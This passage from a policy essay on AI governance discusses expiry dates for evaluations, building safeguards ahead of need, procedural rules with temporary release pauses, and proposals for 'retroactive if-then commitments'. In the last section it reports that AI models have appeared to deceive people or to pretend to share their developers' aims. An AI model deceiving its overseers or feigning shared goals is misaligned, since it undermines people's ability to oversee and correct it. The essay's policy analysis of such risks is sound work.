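An expiry date forces people to look again even if no signpost has moved. The faster things change, the sooner that date has to come. AI developers must file disclosure statements, which are valid for two years in New York and one year in Illinois. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold in two years and eightfold in one. If it doubles every two months, it grows about 4,000-fold in two years and 64-fold in one.

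METR's template deals with this by making evaluations expire after six months or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, whichever comes first. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips. In the example from Anthropic's policy, it normally grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase takes more than seven months and the six-month limit applies. If the pace doubled, the evaluation would expire after less than four months, without anyone having to make a new decision.

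Most expiries will be false alarms because nothing important will have changed. A company releasing models every few weeks may find even a fast renewal burdensome. Renewal can also become a formality, as Translarna's long run of renewals suggests.

A rule meant to protect against surprises should also put the expiry date on the permission, so that the developer has to stop when it lapses. If a safeguard or restriction lapses instead, the developer becomes freer. The Colorado guidelines were restrictions, and when they expired the lower river lost its automatic cuts.

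### Safeguards built before they are due

Another way to cope with surprises is to shorten the lead times in the table by doing most of the work in advance. If the pace unexpectedly doubles, a safeguard that takes nine months will be 4.5 months late, but one with only a month of work left will be two weeks late. A shorter lead time protects against errors in the forecast, whatever caused them. Dutch engineers do this when they give a dike foundations strong enough for a higher one.

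Building a safeguard early costs money that may be wasted. Suppose it costs $20 million and there is a 40% chance that a company will need it. Waiting then has an expected cost of 40% of the sum of $20 million and the harm done by being late. This is more than the $20 million cost of building now if the harm would exceed $30 million, which is a low threshold for a danger that could kill people.

Specialised safeguards, such as filters for questions about weapons, can't be built until someone has described the danger. But some measures help against many kinds of danger, including secure storage of the model's weights, detailed logs, and a tested way to withdraw a model or restrict it to known users. Kolt and colleagues likewise want policymakers to be able to act early and on a large scale before they know exactly what they will face.

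These measures have limits too. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall stolen copies or published weights. Attackers also learn, so a filter finished a year early may need rebuilding by the time it is due.

### Writing procedures instead of responses

Several of these designs prescribe a procedure and leave the response open. Kolt and colleagues support this approach because they consider very detailed rules meant to cover every contingency "inherently limited". Legislators can reasonably decide who gathers information, who acts on it and how fast, without knowing what the information will be. A procedure also stays useful longer than a list of tests. METR's tests became unreliable for the best models, but a duty to test and explain the results would still make sense.

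Critics can reply that a procedure without a prescribed response leaves the decision to the discretion of whoever runs it later, and that person may face the same temptation the rule was meant to control. Kolt and colleagues compared four frameworks for governing AI and found that all had some means of adapting, but none specified what information would lead to a change. One was the American executive order of October 2023, which any president could modify and which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

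In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes combining the two approaches in public bodies. Stricter controls would start automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared, and officials would also review the whole arrangement every three or six months. Xavier has not tested the proposal. Somebody would still have to list the capabilities and incidents, and the reviews would have to catch anything not on the list.

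Rule writers can give a procedure more force by attaching a temporary response to it. For example, a notice to the committee could stop a company from releasing any new model for 14 days, while its existing models stayed in use. The committee would have to end or extend the pause within those 14 days. The company would know in advance the longest delay a false alarm could cause, and nobody would need to know what the danger was. But 20 notices a year could block releases for 280 days. If the rule allowed only three pauses a year, they could block releases for at most 42 days without the committee's agreement, the same as the delay Anthropic chose for itself in November 2026.

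The procedure could also make rules slower to loosen than to tighten. A committee might be able to add a safeguard at once but have to give three months' public notice before removing one. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay for changes to economic rules. For AI, that delay would be far too long if it also applied to tightening, but it would do less harm if it applied only to loosening. Companies would still object that a mistaken safeguard could stay in place for months, and they might resist adding safeguards they couldn't quickly remove.

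### Honouring triggers that nobody wrote

Some advocates of if-then commitments believe AI has already passed the triggers that people would once have chosen. They propose "retroactive if-then commitments", under which companies would act as if they had written such rules several years ago. For example, someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI model appeared to deceive people or to pretend to share its developers' aims. Models have since done this or come close to it. The advocates conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them in place.

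The argument is right that people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, and that each small step makes the next seem normal. A written trigger is supposed to prevent this, but AI companies had no written triggers before 2023. The advocates also argue that it doesn't matter whether a model has clearly crossed the line, since a sensible rule would call for a pause as soon as the model looked potentially dangerous.

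One answer is that anyone choosing a trigger for 2020 today already knows what happened, so they can pick one that AI has or hasn't passed, depending on whether they favor a pause. A rule actually written in 2020 might also have used a poor signpost, such as a benchmark that later models passed without becoming dangerous. Unemployment similarly reached the Bank of England's 7% threshold before the economy was ready for higher interest rates.

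Another answer follows from Kydland and Prescott's argument. A commitment is useful partly because people change their plans when they hear of it. Companies that had promised in 2020 to pause at the first sign of deception would have had a reason to start working on ways to detect and prevent it. A rule invented after the signs appear could not have given them that reason. It is a new proposal for a pause, which people should judge on present evidence, and signs of deception may be strong evidence in its favour.

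The proposed pause also has no clear end. Safety researchers disagree about a lot, so a pause that lasts until they agree could last indefinitely. It would be easier to defend if it had a fixed length, or if it named a body to decide when the safeguards were good enough.

Companies can write down now what would alarm them in two years' time, so that nobody can later claim critics chose the trigger in hindsight. If one of those things happened, the company would have to publish the old statement beside its current view and explain what it had learned since. The explanation might be good, but outsiders could compare it with what the company said earlier.
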